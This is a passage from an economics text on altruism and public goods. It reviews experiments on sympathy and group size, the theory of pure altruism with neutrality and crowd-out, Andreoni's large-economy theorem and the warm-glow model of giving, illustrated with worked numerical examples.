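An experiment without repetition removes both signalling and insurance. *Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) used such an experiment and also dealt with another weakness of the standard game, where raising *m* makes a contribution both cheaper for the giver and more valuable to the others. It gave each contribution an "internal" return for the giver and a separate "external" return for each other member. The sympathy threshold is then (1 − internal return) / (external return × (*n* − 1)). If the internal return stays at 0.4 in a group of two, doubling the external return from 0.4 to 0.8 halves the threshold from 1.5 to 0.75. Neither a selfish person nor someone who enjoys the size of the gift as such has a reason to react to this change.

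Subjects faced ten combinations of returns and group size without learning other people's choices in between. According to an earlier version of the study, *Altruism and Noisy Behavior in One-Shot Public Goods Experiments*, contributions generally rose with the external return and with group size. The effect of the external return is good evidence that people care what a gift does for others. The effect of group size is weaker evidence, because the groups had only two or four members and Andreoni later read the same results as showing no clear effect of size.

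*Giving gifts to groups* (Andreoni, 2007) reports an experiment that directly tested how the value of a gift depends on the number of people who receive it. Each of 120 subjects made 24 decisions. A typical one was to divide 60 tokens between holding them at 20 cents each and passing them at 10 cents each "to each of 2 other people". The number of recipients ranged from one to nine, the values of held and passed tokens also varied, and each subject was paid for one decision chosen at random. Half the subjects belonged to groups whose members could all pass tokens to one another, while the other half passed tokens to people who could not pass any back. Behaviour did not differ significantly between the two arrangements.

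To describe the results, Andreoni supposed that a benefit of *x* to each of *n* recipients is worth as much to the giver as a benefit of *n*ᵇ*x* to one recipient. If *b* is 1, the giver adds up the benefits, as in Edgeworth's formula, and if *b* is 0, the giver cares only about the average benefit. The best single estimate of *b* was 0.68. At that value, a gift that brings a dollar to each of two people is worth about as much to the giver as one that brings $1.59 to a single person. Each additional person's dollar is worth less to the giver than the last, and Andreoni calculated that the 101st person's is worth 15 cents and the 1,001st person's 7 cents.

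Subjects differed widely. After setting aside 11 who were perfectly selfish, Andreoni could estimate preferences in this way for 109. Of these, 17% added benefits in full, 25% cared only about the average benefit, and 58% fell in between.

If (*n* − 1)^0.68 replaces *n* − 1 in the threshold and *m* stays at 0.3, the weight that a person must put on a single other player falls from 1.1 in a group of four to 0.10 in a group of a hundred, far less than it does with *n* − 1. But if the group shares out a fixed 1.2, the required weight rises from 1.1 in a group of four to 3.6 in a group of a hundred and about 69 in a group of a million. Almost nobody values a stranger 69 times as much as themselves. Diluted sympathy thus lies between Edgeworth's sum and Olson's zero, and when a great many people share a fixed benefit it leads to Olson's conclusion. These figures extrapolate an estimate from nine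 recipients much further than the experiment can support, and they leave out the 17% who do not dilute, who would make up a growing share of the givers in large groups.

In the experiment, the average gift rose with the number of recipients, although Andreoni also concluded that it will decline as a group grows because people get less satisfaction from each extra recipient. When a token was worth 10 cents to its holder if kept or 10 cents to every recipient if passed, subjects passed about 24% of their tokens with one recipient, 34% with three and 38% with nine. The estimated preferences have an elasticity of substitution of 1.7, which is consistent with these averages. People with an elasticity above 1 spend more on something when its price falls, and extra recipients lower the price of doing a given amount of good.

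Others have found that sympathy adds up across people to a much smaller extent than Andreoni found. Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues (2013) let one person decide whether to provide a good whose costs fell on other people. The number of payers varied, but each lost the same amount. Deciders provided the good significantly less often with three payers than with one. Going from three payers to six, and from six to forty, made no further difference, so the average decider took the payers into account but gave forty of them no more weight than three.

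That experiment concerned harm to others and Andreoni's concerned benefits, and people may treat harms and benefits differently. In both experiments, though, concern for a group grew more slowly than the size of the group.

### Large groups with tiny returns

Isaac and colleagues had run only one cash group with an *m* near zero, the case that worried Olson most. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested more such groups in *Public good provision by large groups*. They linked laboratories at four German universities over the internet, with a silent video feed to show subjects that the others were real. Everyone received €1.20 in each of ten rounds, played for cash, and stayed in the same group throughout. In the linked laboratories, the researchers ran eight groups for each of thirteen combinations of *n* and *m*. The table shows the sympathy threshold for each combination and the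 average share of money that people contributed.

| People | *m* | Threshold λ | Share contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 11.1% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 10.3% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 12.0% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 15.5% |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19.5% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 13.4% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 20.2% |
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 19.0% |
| 60 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 26.0% |
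| 30 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 25.6% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 22.8% |
| 40 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 30.6% |

Contributions rise fairly steadily as the threshold falls. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.85, where −1 would mean that a lower threshold always came with higher contributions. The three combinations with a threshold near 0.83 have very different group sizes and returns, but contributions in all three were between 10 and 12%.

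The largest exceptions are the group of eight, which gave more than its place in the table suggests, and the groups of a hundred, which gave less. Dilution would produce both exceptions. With Andreoni's exponent of 0.68 in the formula, the rank correlation rises to about 0.96, even though that exponent comes from a different experiment on another continent. The effect also appears in individual comparisons. Raising *m* from 0.02 to 0.04 in a group of 60 halves the threshold, and contributions rose from 11.1% to 20.2%. Raising the group size from 60 to 100 at an *m* of 0.02 cuts the threshold by two fifths, but contributions rose only from 11.1% to 13.4%.

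Weimann and colleagues explained cooperation without mentioning sympathy. They think people cooperate when it is obvious that doing so would benefit everyone, and they measure how obvious it is by the gap between *m* and 1/*n*, the smallest return at which a contribution is worth more to the group than it costs. Adding the square of the gap as a second term gave the best fit in eight of twelve regressions. A rival measure, the share of the group that must contribute for the contributors to break even, is nearly the same as the sympathy threshold, and it fit best in only two. But on rank order alone, the gap does about as well as diluted sympathy, with a correlation of 0.94. The data cannot show whether people contribute because they care about the others' gains or because they can see that the gains exist.

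Weimann and colleagues found that a hundred people with an *m* of 0.04 contributed 22.8% on average, not significantly less than eight people with an *m* of 0.25. They concluded, against Olson, that a negligible individual impact does not prevent large groups from cooperating. That is right for the ten rounds as a whole, but by the tenth round the groups of 60 and 100 with an *m* of 0.02 or 0.04 were contributing only 3 to 8%, and the group of eight 13%. Any sympathy that remains after ten rounds of seeing what other people contribute is weak, at least among strangers.

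Two other studies that Weimann and colleagues review fit the general pattern. Diederich and others (2016) ran an internet experiment with groups of 10, 40 and 100 and an *m* of 0.3, and found that group size had a weak positive effect on contributions. Nosenzo and others (2015) compared small groups and found a strong positive effect at an *m* of 0.3 but none at 0.75, where larger groups gave less in the later rounds.

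### Are contributions mistakes?

A sceptic can reply that none of this is evidence of any motive, because some players don't understand the game. In the linear game the selfish choice is to give zero and nobody can give less, so every mistake raises the average contribution. If many students click at random or misread the instructions, the result will look like generosity.

*Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments: Kindness or Confusion?* (Andreoni, 1995) tests this by paying some subjects according to the rank of their earnings instead of the earnings themselves. The prizes add up to a fixed amount, so one player's gain is a loss to others. Contributing a token lowers the contributor's rank and can raise other people's. If this costs a sympathetic person 10 cents, the others gain 10 cents between them, so contributing is worthwhile only if λ is at least 1. Sympathy of the usual strength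 therefore gives no reason to contribute, and the remaining contributions look like confusion.

Contributions fell sharply when subjects were paid by rank. Andreoni concluded that about half of all cooperation came from subjects who understood free riding and chose to cooperate out of some form of kindness. This result gives both sides of the debate some support, since it leaves a large share of cooperation to confusion. Anderson and colleagues doubt that the split is exact, because paying by rank changes the game itself. People may make fewer mistakes, or different ones, when they are competing for rank.

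Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996) were more sceptical, arguing in *Altruism, Reputation, and Noise in Linear Public Goods Experiments* that many past findings fit a model in which people vary at random and are, on average, neither altruistic nor spiteful. In a later experiment with groups of four, they varied what a token was worth to its owner and found a good deal of noise, a small warm glow and no concern for other people's payoffs. Subjects tended to contribute when doing so cost them less than about 2.2 units, regardless of how much the others gained.

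Anderson and colleagues replied that this rule is almost impossible to distinguish from weak sympathy when the group always has four members. With a λ of 0.067, a person with three others to consider will contribute when the token is worth up to about 1.2 times its public value, accepting a loss of up to about 20%. The two rules predict different choices for only three of the combinations of values in the experiment. Two of these are very close to the dividing line, and in the third the choice changed the subject's payoff by 1.65 cents.

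Varying the number of players is more informative, because mistakes and sympathy respond to it differently. Anderson and colleagues combined Edgeworth's objective with the assumption that people make errors, and that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. Let *c* be the net cost of contributing a dollar once the giver has counted the others' gains, so that *c* = 1 − *m* − λ(*n* − 1)*m*, and let *s* measure how noisy people's decisions are. The probability of choosing a gift *g* is then proportional to

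exp(−*cg*/*s*).

If *s* is close to zero, nearly everyone makes the best choice. If it is very large, people choose at random and give half their money on average. Average giving lies between zero and half their money when *c* is positive, and between half and all of it when *c* is negative.

For selfish players λ is 0, so *c* equals 1 − *m* whatever the group size. Noise alone can explain why people give more at an *m* of 0.75 than at 0.3, because a mistake costs less, but not why they give more in a group of 40 than in a group of four at the same *m*. Warm glow cannot explain this either if it depends only on the size of one's own gift, because the same gift then produces the same glow in both groups.

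Anderson and colleagues fitted the formula to the last five rounds of the Isaac and Walker experiments and the cash groups of 40. At an *m* of 0.3, average contributions were 6% with four people, 23% with ten and 58% with 40. The best estimate of λ was 0.067, with a standard error of 0.001, so the effect is very unlikely to be chance. When they added warm glow to the model, its estimated effect was negative and insignificant. At this λ and *m*, contributing becomes worthwhile in a group of about 36, which explains why people in groups of 40 gave a little over half.

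The estimate has two weaknesses. The evidence for sympathy comes mainly from the groups of 40, because most of the predicted rise from four people to ten comes from a difference in stakes. People in groups of four had 62 tokens each and people in groups of ten had 25, and in the model mistakes cost less money when the stakes are smaller. Anderson and colleagues also found no sign of altruism when they used only the data with an *m* of 0.75.

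A constant λ of 0.067 also doesn't carry over to larger groups. In a group of a hundred with an *m* of 0.3, contributing a token would be worth far more than it costs, and the model implies that people should give more than nine tenths of their money. The students in Isaac and colleagues' experiments gave 30 to 40% in the later rounds. Part of the shortfall comes from absent students, whom the software recorded as giving nothing, and the tiny rewards may explain more of it. The shortfall would also arise if people gave 99 strangers little more total weight than 39, as the deciders in Kesternich and colleagues' study did with their payers.

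## Altruism as a demand for a public good

Players in a linear public goods game share the money they raise, so each is both a possible giver and a beneficiary. Donors to a shelter usually don't need a bed there themselves, but they want other people to have one. Because all the donors want this, the recipients' welfare is a public good among them, and a donor can free ride on the others without being selfish.

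The historian Philippe Fontaine, in *From Philanthropy to "Altruism"*, traces much of economists' early work on altruism to a study of American philanthropy that the Russell Sage Foundation agreed to fund in 1958. Kenneth Boulding wrote a paper for it in which people put weights on one another's utility, as Edgeworth's contractors had. Gary Becker wrote notes that he never published, but he later returned to the subject in *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974), where he recalled that he had put the living standard of "poorer" people into the utility functions of "richer" ones.

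If several rich people care about the same poor people, each of them gains when another gives. Peter Warr worked out the consequences in 1982, and Roberts (1984), in *A Positive Model of Private Charity and Public Transfers*, did so without relying on the details of any particular charity. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) gave the theory its standard form, in which a donor cares only about their own consumption *c* and the total *G* that the charity receives. This is pure altruism, since the donor does not care who paid.

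### One donor, then a hundred

Suppose that each donor has wealth *w* and maximises

(1 − *a*) ln *c* + *a* ln *G*,

where *a* measures how much the donor cares about the charity. Let *a* be 0.02 and *w* be $50,000. A donor who is alone spends the fraction *a* of their wealth on charity, which is $1,000.

If other people already give a total of *H*, the donor can treat *H* as extra wealth that happens to be in the charity's account. The donor has *w* + *H* to divide between consumption and charity, and wants the charity to have the fraction *a* of it. So *G* = *a*(*w* + *H*), and the donor's own gift is

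*g* = *aw* − (1 − *a*)*H*.

Each dollar that others give lowers this donor's gift by 98 cents, so the donor gives nothing once the others' gifts reach $1,020. If *n* identical donors each respond this way to the others' gifts, they give a total of *anw* / (*n*(1 − *a*) + *a*).

| Donors | Each gives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000.00 | $1,000.00 |
| 2 | $505.05 | $1,010.10 |
| 10 | $101.83 | $1,018.33 |
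| 100 | $10.20 | $1,020.20 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.001 | $1,020.41 |

A million donors together give about $20 more than one donor would give alone, but they would all prefer to give more if the others did too. If a hundred of them could sign a binding agreement to give equal amounts, they would choose $1,000 each, and the charity would receive $100,000 instead of $1,020.

### Who gives when wealth differs

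For anyone who does give, *H* is the total minus their own gift. Putting that into *G* = *a*(*w* + *H*) and rearranging gives

*g* = *w* − *w*\*, where *w*\* = (1 − *a*)*G*/*a*.

People with less than the cutoff *w*\* give nothing, and people with more give away everything above it. When *a* is 0.02, *w*\* is 49 times the total the charity receives.

If three people have wealth of $52,000, $51,500 and $50,000, each gives whatever they have above a cutoff of about $51,227. The richest gives $773, the next gives $273 and the third gives nothing, for a total of about $1,045. The example uses similar wealth levels because a second person gives only if their wealth is more than 98% of the richest person's.

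The formula also implies that everyone who gives has the same amount left to spend on themselves, here $51,227. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove this for any preferences that everyone shares. Contributors then also have equal utility, however unequal their initial wealth. If households in the poorest and richest quarters of the population both give, this version of the theory implies that they live equally well.

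An example by Howard Margolis, which Friedman retells in *More on Altruism*, shows another odd consequence. Someone earns $100,000, gives $10,000 to the Red Cross and then gets a $10,000 raise. The needs the Red Cross meets are much the same as before, so an extra dollar there is still worth as much to the donor. If $90,000 was the right amount to spend at home, it is still about right, and virtually all of the raise should go to the Red Cross. A 10% raise would therefore double the gift. According to a survey by Andreoni, studies up to 1995 typically found that 10% more income goes with 4 to 8% more giving.

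### Neutrality and complete crowd-out

Suppose the government takes $200 from the richest of the three people and gives it to the second richest. They now have $51,800 and $51,700. Each still keeps $51,227, so their gifts change to $573 and $473, and the charity still gets $1,045. The transfer has changed only the sizes of the two gifts, a result called neutrality.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, showed that the result doesn't depend on logarithms or on people having the same tastes. Each contributor balances their own consumption against the charity's total, and the balance they choose ties the two together, so that *cᵢ* = φ*ᵢ*(*G*). The function φ*ᵢ* can differ from person to person, but it rises with *G* if people want more of both things as they get richer. Now add up all the contributors' budgets. Writing *W* for their combined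 wealth,

*W* − *G* = Σ φ*ᵢ*(*G*).

As *G* rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so only one value of *G* satisfies the equation. That value depends on the contributors' combined wealth but not on how it is divided among them, so redistributing wealth among them does not change *G*. Each person's consumption depends only on *G*, so it does not change either. Each person's gift must therefore rise or fall by exactly the amount they gained or lost.

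Complete crowd-out follows from the same equation. If the government taxes the two donors $100 each and gives the charity $200, their combined consumption is still *W* − *G*, where *G* now includes the grant. Because the equation is unchanged, each donor gives $100 less and the charity receives the same total as before.

Neutrality requires that everyone who loses money was already contributing and that nobody loses more than their gift, because a donor can't offset a tax of $300 by cutting a gift of $273. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that larger redistributions change who contributes, and therefore the total. They also showed that the equilibrium is unique, so a move from one equilibrium to another can't explain neutrality's apparent failures.

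When these conditions don't hold, neutrality fails, but sometimes only slightly. If the government takes $100 from the third person, who gives nothing, and gives it to the charity, the two donors are in the same position as if they had received the $100 themselves. They cut their gifts by $99, so the charity gains $1. Private giving stops altogether only when the grant is larger than the total that the richest donor would want, about $1,061 here. Beyond that point, each further dollar of grant raises the total by a dollar.

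Roberts thought that government transfers had already replaced private relief of the poor in the United States. In his model, politicians seeking votes transfer more to the poor than altruistic taxpayers would choose, so private charity to the poor falls to zero. Americans gave $53.6 billion to charity in 1981, but Roberts found that very little of it went to the poor. He dated the decline in private relief to the 1930s, when the federal government entered the field. This is the best historical support for the theory, but it doesn't explain why Americans gave the rest of the $53.6 billion to other causes.

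Neutrality can also hold beyond a single charity. If you and I support different causes and a third person gives to both, the three of us can undo a transfer between you and me. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, describes how Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell extended such chains to gifts within families and found that every tax, subsidy and transfer became neutral. They took this as a sign that something was wrong with the theory, since hardly anyone believes that taxes don't affect what people consume.

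The theory makes some redistribution from poor to rich look attractive. Suppose that one person with $52,000 is the only donor to a charity, and a hundred people with $50,000 each also benefit from the donations. If $1 is taken from each of the hundred and given to the donor, the donor will keep $98 and give $2 more to the charity. Each of the hundred values an extra dollar in the charity at about 98 cents, so each loses $1 and gains about $1.96. Faias and colleagues credit Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler with the general result that such a transfer can leave everyone better off.

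*Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports an experiment that tested Warr's theorem by redistributing income within groups without warning. Total contributions stayed the same, as the theorem implies, but individuals changed their own gifts by less than it predicts. The unchanged total is weak evidence for altruism, because the total also stays the same if the people who lose money cut back too little and the people who gain it add too little by the same amount. Givers of any kind would produce this result if they gave the same fixed fraction of each extra dollar.

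### Finding the free riders

A single wealth cutoff is enough to identify who will give when everyone has the same tastes, but not when tastes differ. Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, replaced the cutoff with each person's "free rider inducing supply", the amount that others must provide before that person stops giving. In the logarithmic case it is *aw*/(1 − *a*), which was $1,020 for the donor with $50,000. A person gives if the equilibrium total is below this amount and free rides otherwise.

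| Person | Wealth | *a* | Stops giving when others provide | Would give alone | Gives in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 0.03 | $1,546 | $1,500 | $911 |
| B | $75,000 | 0.02 | $1,531 | $1,500 | $607 |
| C | $140,000 | 0.01 | $1,414 | $1,400 | $0 |
| D | $50,000 | 0.02 | $1,020 | $1,000 | $0 |

The method starts with A, who stops giving at the highest total. A is certain to give, and alone would provide $1,500. B stops only when the total reaches $1,531, so B gives too, and together they provide $1,518. C stops at $1,414 and D at a lower total, so neither gives. The richest person in the group free rides on someone with about a third as much money. All four care about the charity, and each would give at least $1,000 if the others weren't there.

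Bergstrom, Blume and Varian had proposed guessing a set of contributors, solving for the equilibrium, and starting again if anyone's behaviour doesn't fit. Andreoni and McGuire's ranking avoids this trial and error. At each step, one checks only whether the people already on the list are rich enough to provide, without the next person's help, the amount of the good at which that person would stop giving. Andreoni and McGuire also meant the method for questions beyond charity, such as which countries will pay to protect the ozone layer. Name-Correa and Yildirim later studied which people a fundraiser should ask when asking costs money, and found that the answer again depends on incomes as well as preferences.

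### Andreoni's theorem

In the first table everybody gives, but each gift is only a millionth of $1,020, about a tenth of a cent. Universal giving occurs there only because the donors are identical. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, asked what happens when donors differ and the population grows. He assumed that people treat one another's gifts as fixed, that they want more of both consumption and charity as they get richer, and that wealth varies continuously up to some maximum. Preferences come in a finite number of types, each with its own wealth cutoff for giving. Under these assumptions, as the population grows, the fraction of people who contribute and the average gift both shrink to zero, while the total levels off at a finite amount.

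The proof is easiest to follow with one type. The total is the sum of every contributor's wealth above the cutoff, so the average gift per head is

*G*/*n* = (1/*n*) Σ (*wᵢ* − *w*\*), summed over people with *wᵢ* above *w*\*.

As the population grows, the cutoff climbs towards the maximum wealth, and the share of people above it shrinks to zero. If the cutoff instead always stayed some fixed distance below the maximum, a fixed share of people would have wealth above it. Their gifts would keep the average gift above some positive number, so the total would grow without limit as more people arrived. But the cutoff rises with the total, so it would eventually pass the maximum wealth, contradicting the assumption that it stayed below.

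With several types, every type's income cutoff rises as total contributions grow. Types drop out one after another, until only the richest members of the type that is hardest to discourage still contribute. The argument also applies to a population in which no two people have the same tastes, if people are ranked by Andreoni and McGuire's number and newcomers resemble the people already there.

The table below uses an *a* of 0.02 and spreads wealth evenly between zero and $100,000.

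| People | Cutoff | Number who give | Share who give | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $98,000 | 2 | 2% | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | $99,798 | 20 | 0.2% | $2,037 |
| 1,000,000 | $99,980 | 202 | 0.02% | $2,040 |

The number of contributors rises only with the square root of the population, and the amount each one gives falls from about $1,000 in the smallest group to $10 in the largest.

Andreoni compared the theory's predictions with figures on American charity, which Chung (2024) quotes in *Differentiated Public Goods*. Two national surveys found that over 85% of households gave. The average gift in 1971 was more than $200 per household, ranging from $70 in the lowest quarter of incomes to $350 in the highest. Estimates of crowd-out ran from 5 to 28 cents on the dollar, while the theory implies close to 100.

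People fall far short of the cutoff. In the example, it is 49 times the total, and Americans gave over $260 billion in 2005, which would put it at about $13 trillion. A stronger taste for charity doesn't close this gap. Someone with $50,000 will give to a cause that already receives $260 billion only if *a* is so close to 1 that they would keep less than a cent as the sole donor.

Participation in charitable giving has fallen since Andreoni wrote. The Generosity Commission's *Everyday Actions* cites survey data showing that as many as 20 million American households stopped giving between 2010 and 2016. The theorem does not explain this decline, because the population grew by only a few per cent in those years and far more households still give than the theorem predicts.

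### Changing the assumptions

Andreoni concluded that donors must have motives other than altruism. Before accepting this, one should ask whether some other assumption is to blame.

The theorem holds the need fixed, but a larger country has more people in need as well as more donors. If donors care about how well the average recipient lives, this makes no difference, because dividing *G* by the number of recipients inside a logarithm does not change anyone's choice. If their concern grows with the number of recipients, as in Edgeworth's sum, the average gift no longer shrinks to zero as the population grows. Suppose that one person in need arrives with every donor, and that donors maximise ln *c* + (*n*/49) ln(*G*/*n*), which for a single donor leads to the same gift as before. With wealth spread evenly up to $100,000, the richest 18% then give, whatever the size of the population. This is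 far more than 0.02%, but it leaves most of the 85% unexplained. Every contributor would also still have the same amount left to live on.

Chung also questions the assumption that all charity is a single good. Someone who cares most about animal rights can't free ride on someone who gives only to environmental causes, even if each cares a little about the other's cause. In Chung's model, people give only to their favourite of many causes. If the number of causes grows more slowly than the number of people, giving still shrinks to nothing. But if it grows in proportion, so that the number of donors for each cause stays limited, a positive share of people keep giving. Neutrality also can't spread from one charity to another through shared donors, since nobody gives to two.

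How far this goes depends on how many people share a favourite cause. According to Andreoni and Payne, the United States had close to 1.3 million charities in 2010, or about one for every 90 households. Most of the fall in giving per donor in the first table occurs between one donor and a hundred, and 90 identical donors would give about $11 each. Chung's result guarantees only that the richest supporter of each cause will give, which is about 1% of households if each cause has 90. Giving to the Red Cross, which has a huge number of supporters, is still a puzzle.

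The remaining possibility is that donors don't see what others give. They don't need to in equilibrium, since everyone chooses at the same time, but their expectations must be right. When people don't know one another's incomes, neutrality holds only if people at every possible income contribute, and if the redistribution neither reveals anything about incomes nor makes what people privately know less useful, according to *Neutrality and the private provision of public goods with incomplete information* (1994). Governments can hardly redistribute income in secret, so the exact result is fragile.

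Free riding in a large population is much less sensitive to mistaken beliefs about what others give. In the example, a donor with $50,000 who gives $200 must believe that everybody else together gives only $816. Doubt explains giving more easily than a mistaken estimate does. If the donor thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody else will give and is otherwise sure that the charity has plenty, the best gift is about $102, however large the population. Someone might reasonably have such a doubt about a neighbour's medical bills, but not about a national charity that has published its income for decades.

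An altruist who never thinks about other people's gifts would give the full $1,000 in a population of any size. The gift alone would not distinguish this person from someone who simply likes giving. But if both read the charity's annual report, the altruist would see the total and stop giving, while the other would continue.

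## Andreoni's model of warm glow

A donor who keeps giving after reading that the charity has plenty must get something from the gift itself. Economists suggested this long before anyone built it into the theory of public goods. *Notes on a Theory of Philanthropy* (Boulding, 1962) describes someone dropping a dime into a blind man's cup. Boulding thought this was a very curious exchange if, as an economist is tempted to say, the donor is paying for a "glow of emotional virtue", because the blind man gives up nothing that matches what the donor receives. He reserved the term genuine philanthropy for gifts that come from identifying with the recipient, and he saw a real moral difference between these and gifts made out of vanity or a wish to be fashionable.

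Others put warm glow into a form that a model could use. In his 1972 essay "Gifts and Exchanges", Kenneth Arrow distinguished the satisfaction people take in others' welfare from the satisfaction of having contributed to it themselves. In 1984 Cornes and Sandler supplied a mechanism, joint production, in which one purchase yields both a private and a public benefit. A vaccination, for example, protects the neighbours as well as the person who gets it, so people who want only their own protection still provide some of the public good. In 1987 Richard Steinberg applied the combination of motives to how donations respond to public spending. Andreoni placed Cornes and Sandler's article just before his own two on the subject in his collection *The Economics of Philanthropy and Fundraising*.

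### One gift, counted twice

Those two articles are *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). In both, a donor's utility is

U(*c*, *G*, *g*),

where *c* is the donor's own consumption, *G* is the total the charity receives and *g* is the donor's own gift. The gift enters twice. Inside *G* it does the same work as anybody else's money, but standing alone as *g* it does something that nobody else's money can do. According to Andreoni and Payne, the name "warm glow" was deliberately a little pejorative, as a reminder that the term is a black box. Sympathy, guilt and social approval could all be inside it, and the model requires only that one's own dollar and another person's are not perfect substitutes.

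EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* describes two special cases of the model. A pure altruist has the utility function U(*c*, *G*) and is the donor assumed in the neutrality theorems. A pure warm-glow giver, whose preferences Andreoni called "egoistic", has the utility function U(*c*, *g*) and does not care how much the charity receives in total. An impure altruist cares about *c*, *G* and *g*.

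Suppose an impure altruist is deciding whether to give one more dollar. The dollar costs them some consumption, adds to the charity's total and adds to the glow. They stop giving when the cost equals the two benefits together:

U*c* = U*G* + U*g*,

where each term is the extra utility from one more dollar of that kind. Without the last term, this is the pure altruist's condition. Without the middle one, it is the condition for buying any private good, and the donor chooses a gift in the same way as a pair of shoes.

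The logarithmic example used for pure altruism extends easily. Let utility be

(1 − *a* − *b*) ln *c* + *a* ln *G* + *b* ln *g*,

where *b* measures the strength of the glow. If other people give *H*, the donor's best gift is the positive solution of

*g*² + [(1 − *a*)*H* − (*a* + *b*)*w*]*g* − *bwH* = 0.

Suppose three donors have $50,000 each, and *a* and *b* add up to 0.02 for each of them. One is a pure altruist, one is a pure warm-glow giver, and the third has *a* and *b* both equal to 0.01. Each would give $1,000 if nobody else gave, so an observer could not tell them apart by their gifts.

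| Others give | Pure altruist gives | Impure altruist gives | Pure warm-glow giver gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $100 | $902 | $953 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $510 | $813 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | $20 | $712 | $1,000 |
| $2,000 | $0 | $624 | $1,000 |

As others give more, the pure altruist's gift falls at a steady rate until it reaches zero. The impure altruist's gift falls by 47 cents on the dollar over the first $100 that others give, but by only 9 cents on the dollar between $1,000 and $2,000. As the charity receives more, another dollar does less good, while the glow from the donor's own dollar stays the same, so glow accounts for a growing share of the decision. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, worked out what this implies as the number of donors grows without limit.

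A logarithmic warm glow makes the first cent of a person's gift infinitely valuable to them, so everyone with any warm glow would give something, but many real households give nothing. If the warm glow from the first dollar is finite instead, people give nothing when they value a dollar spent at home more than the good and the warm glow that the first dollar of a gift would bring.

### An index of altruism

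To compare donors, Andreoni needed a measure of how close each one is to pure altruism. It comes from asking what total each donor would like the charity to have, given what others provide. A pure altruist's answer depends only on *w* + *H*, the donor's wealth plus other people's gifts. An impure altruist's answer also depends on *H* separately. Two situations may have the same *w* + *H*, but where *H* is larger the donor must push the total higher to enjoy the same glow. So the preferred total is a function of two things,

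*G* = *q*(*w* + *H*, *H*).

Let *q*₁ be the rise in the preferred total when *w* + *H* goes up by a dollar, and *q*₂ the additional rise when that dollar comes from other people's gifts. An extra dollar of the donor's own wealth then raises the preferred total by *q*₁, and an extra dollar from others raises it by *q*₁ + *q*₂. Andreoni's index, written θ here, is the ratio of the two:

θ = *q*₁ / (*q*₁ + *q*₂).

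For a pure altruist, *q*₂ is 0 and the index is 1. A pure warm-glow giver doesn't change their gift when others give a dollar, so the total they want rises by the whole dollar and *q*₁ + *q*₂ equals 1. The index is then *q*₁, the share of an extra dollar of income that they would give away. The index therefore lies between 0 and 1, and it is above 0 for anyone who would give away part of a pay rise.

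For the three donors above, when others give $500, the numbers are as follows.

| | Pure altruist | Impure altruist | Pure warm-glow giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in preferred total from $1 of own income | 2.0 cents | 1.9 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Rise in preferred total from $1 given by others | 2.0 cents | 73 cents | 100 cents |
| Index of altruism | 1 | 0.026 | 0.020 |

The donor in the middle column puts equal weight on the charity's total and on the glow, yet the index rates this donor almost the same as someone who doesn't care about the total, because people spend only a small part of any extra dollar on charity. When *q*₁ is 0.02, the index reaches one half only for a donor who cuts their gift by 96 cents when somebody else gives a dollar. Andreoni defined the index to predict the effects of transfers, and it is useful for that, but it is a poor measure of how much of a person's motive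 is altruistic.

### Moving money between givers

Neutrality usually fails once givers feel a warm glow, and the index determines whether a transfer between them raises or lowers the charity's total.

When something changes, each giver's preferred total changes by *q*₁ times the change in their wealth, plus *q*₁ + *q*₂ times the change in other people's gifts. In equilibrium every giver's preferred total is the actual one. Write *t* for *q*₁ + *q*₂, and Δ for a small change. Since other people's gifts are the total less one's own, rearranging gives

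Δ*g* = θΔ*w* − (1/*t* − 1)Δ*G*.

Adding this up over all the givers, and collecting the terms in Δ*G*, gives

Δ*G* = *K* × (the sum of everybody's θΔ*w*), where *K* = 1 / (1 + the sum of everybody's (1/*t* − 1)).

*K* is a positive number no greater than 1 and is the same whoever gains or loses the money. If a dollar moves from one giver to another, total giving changes by *K* times the difference between their indices. It rises when the money goes to the more altruistic of the two, falls when it goes the other way, and stays the same when their indices are equal, so neutrality in this model does not require pure altruism. For example, a transfer between two warm-glow givers who each give away 2% of their income is neutral, since one cuts their gift by as much as the other raises it.

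An example shows why altruism in this sense differs from generosity. Ann is a pure altruist and Bill is a pure warm-glow giver, each with $50,000 and a taste for giving of 0.02. Bill gives $1,000. Ann takes his gift into account and adds $20, for a total of $1,020. If the government transfers $100 from Bill to Ann, Bill cuts his gift by $2 and his consumption by $98. Ann is $100 richer and the charity has lost only $2, so she raises her gift to $23.96, which brings the total to $1,021.96. The transfer from the larger giver to the smaller one therefore raises total giving by $1.96.

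The total rises because Bill, unlike a second pure altruist, doesn't cut his gift by the full amount he loses. The effect is small because Ann wants only 2 cents of each extra dollar to reach the charity. Andreoni's result overturns neutrality in principle, but when people have ordinary tastes for giving, redistributing money among givers still raises little for a charity.

### Taxes, grants and incomplete crowd-out

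When a government taxes donors and gives the proceeds to their charity, a pure altruist cuts their gift by the full amount of the tax, a pure warm-glow giver hardly cuts theirs, and an impure altruist falls in between. Suppose others give $500, and the government then taxes the impure altruist in the table $100 and gives the money to the charity. This donor cuts their gift by $27, so the charity gains $73.

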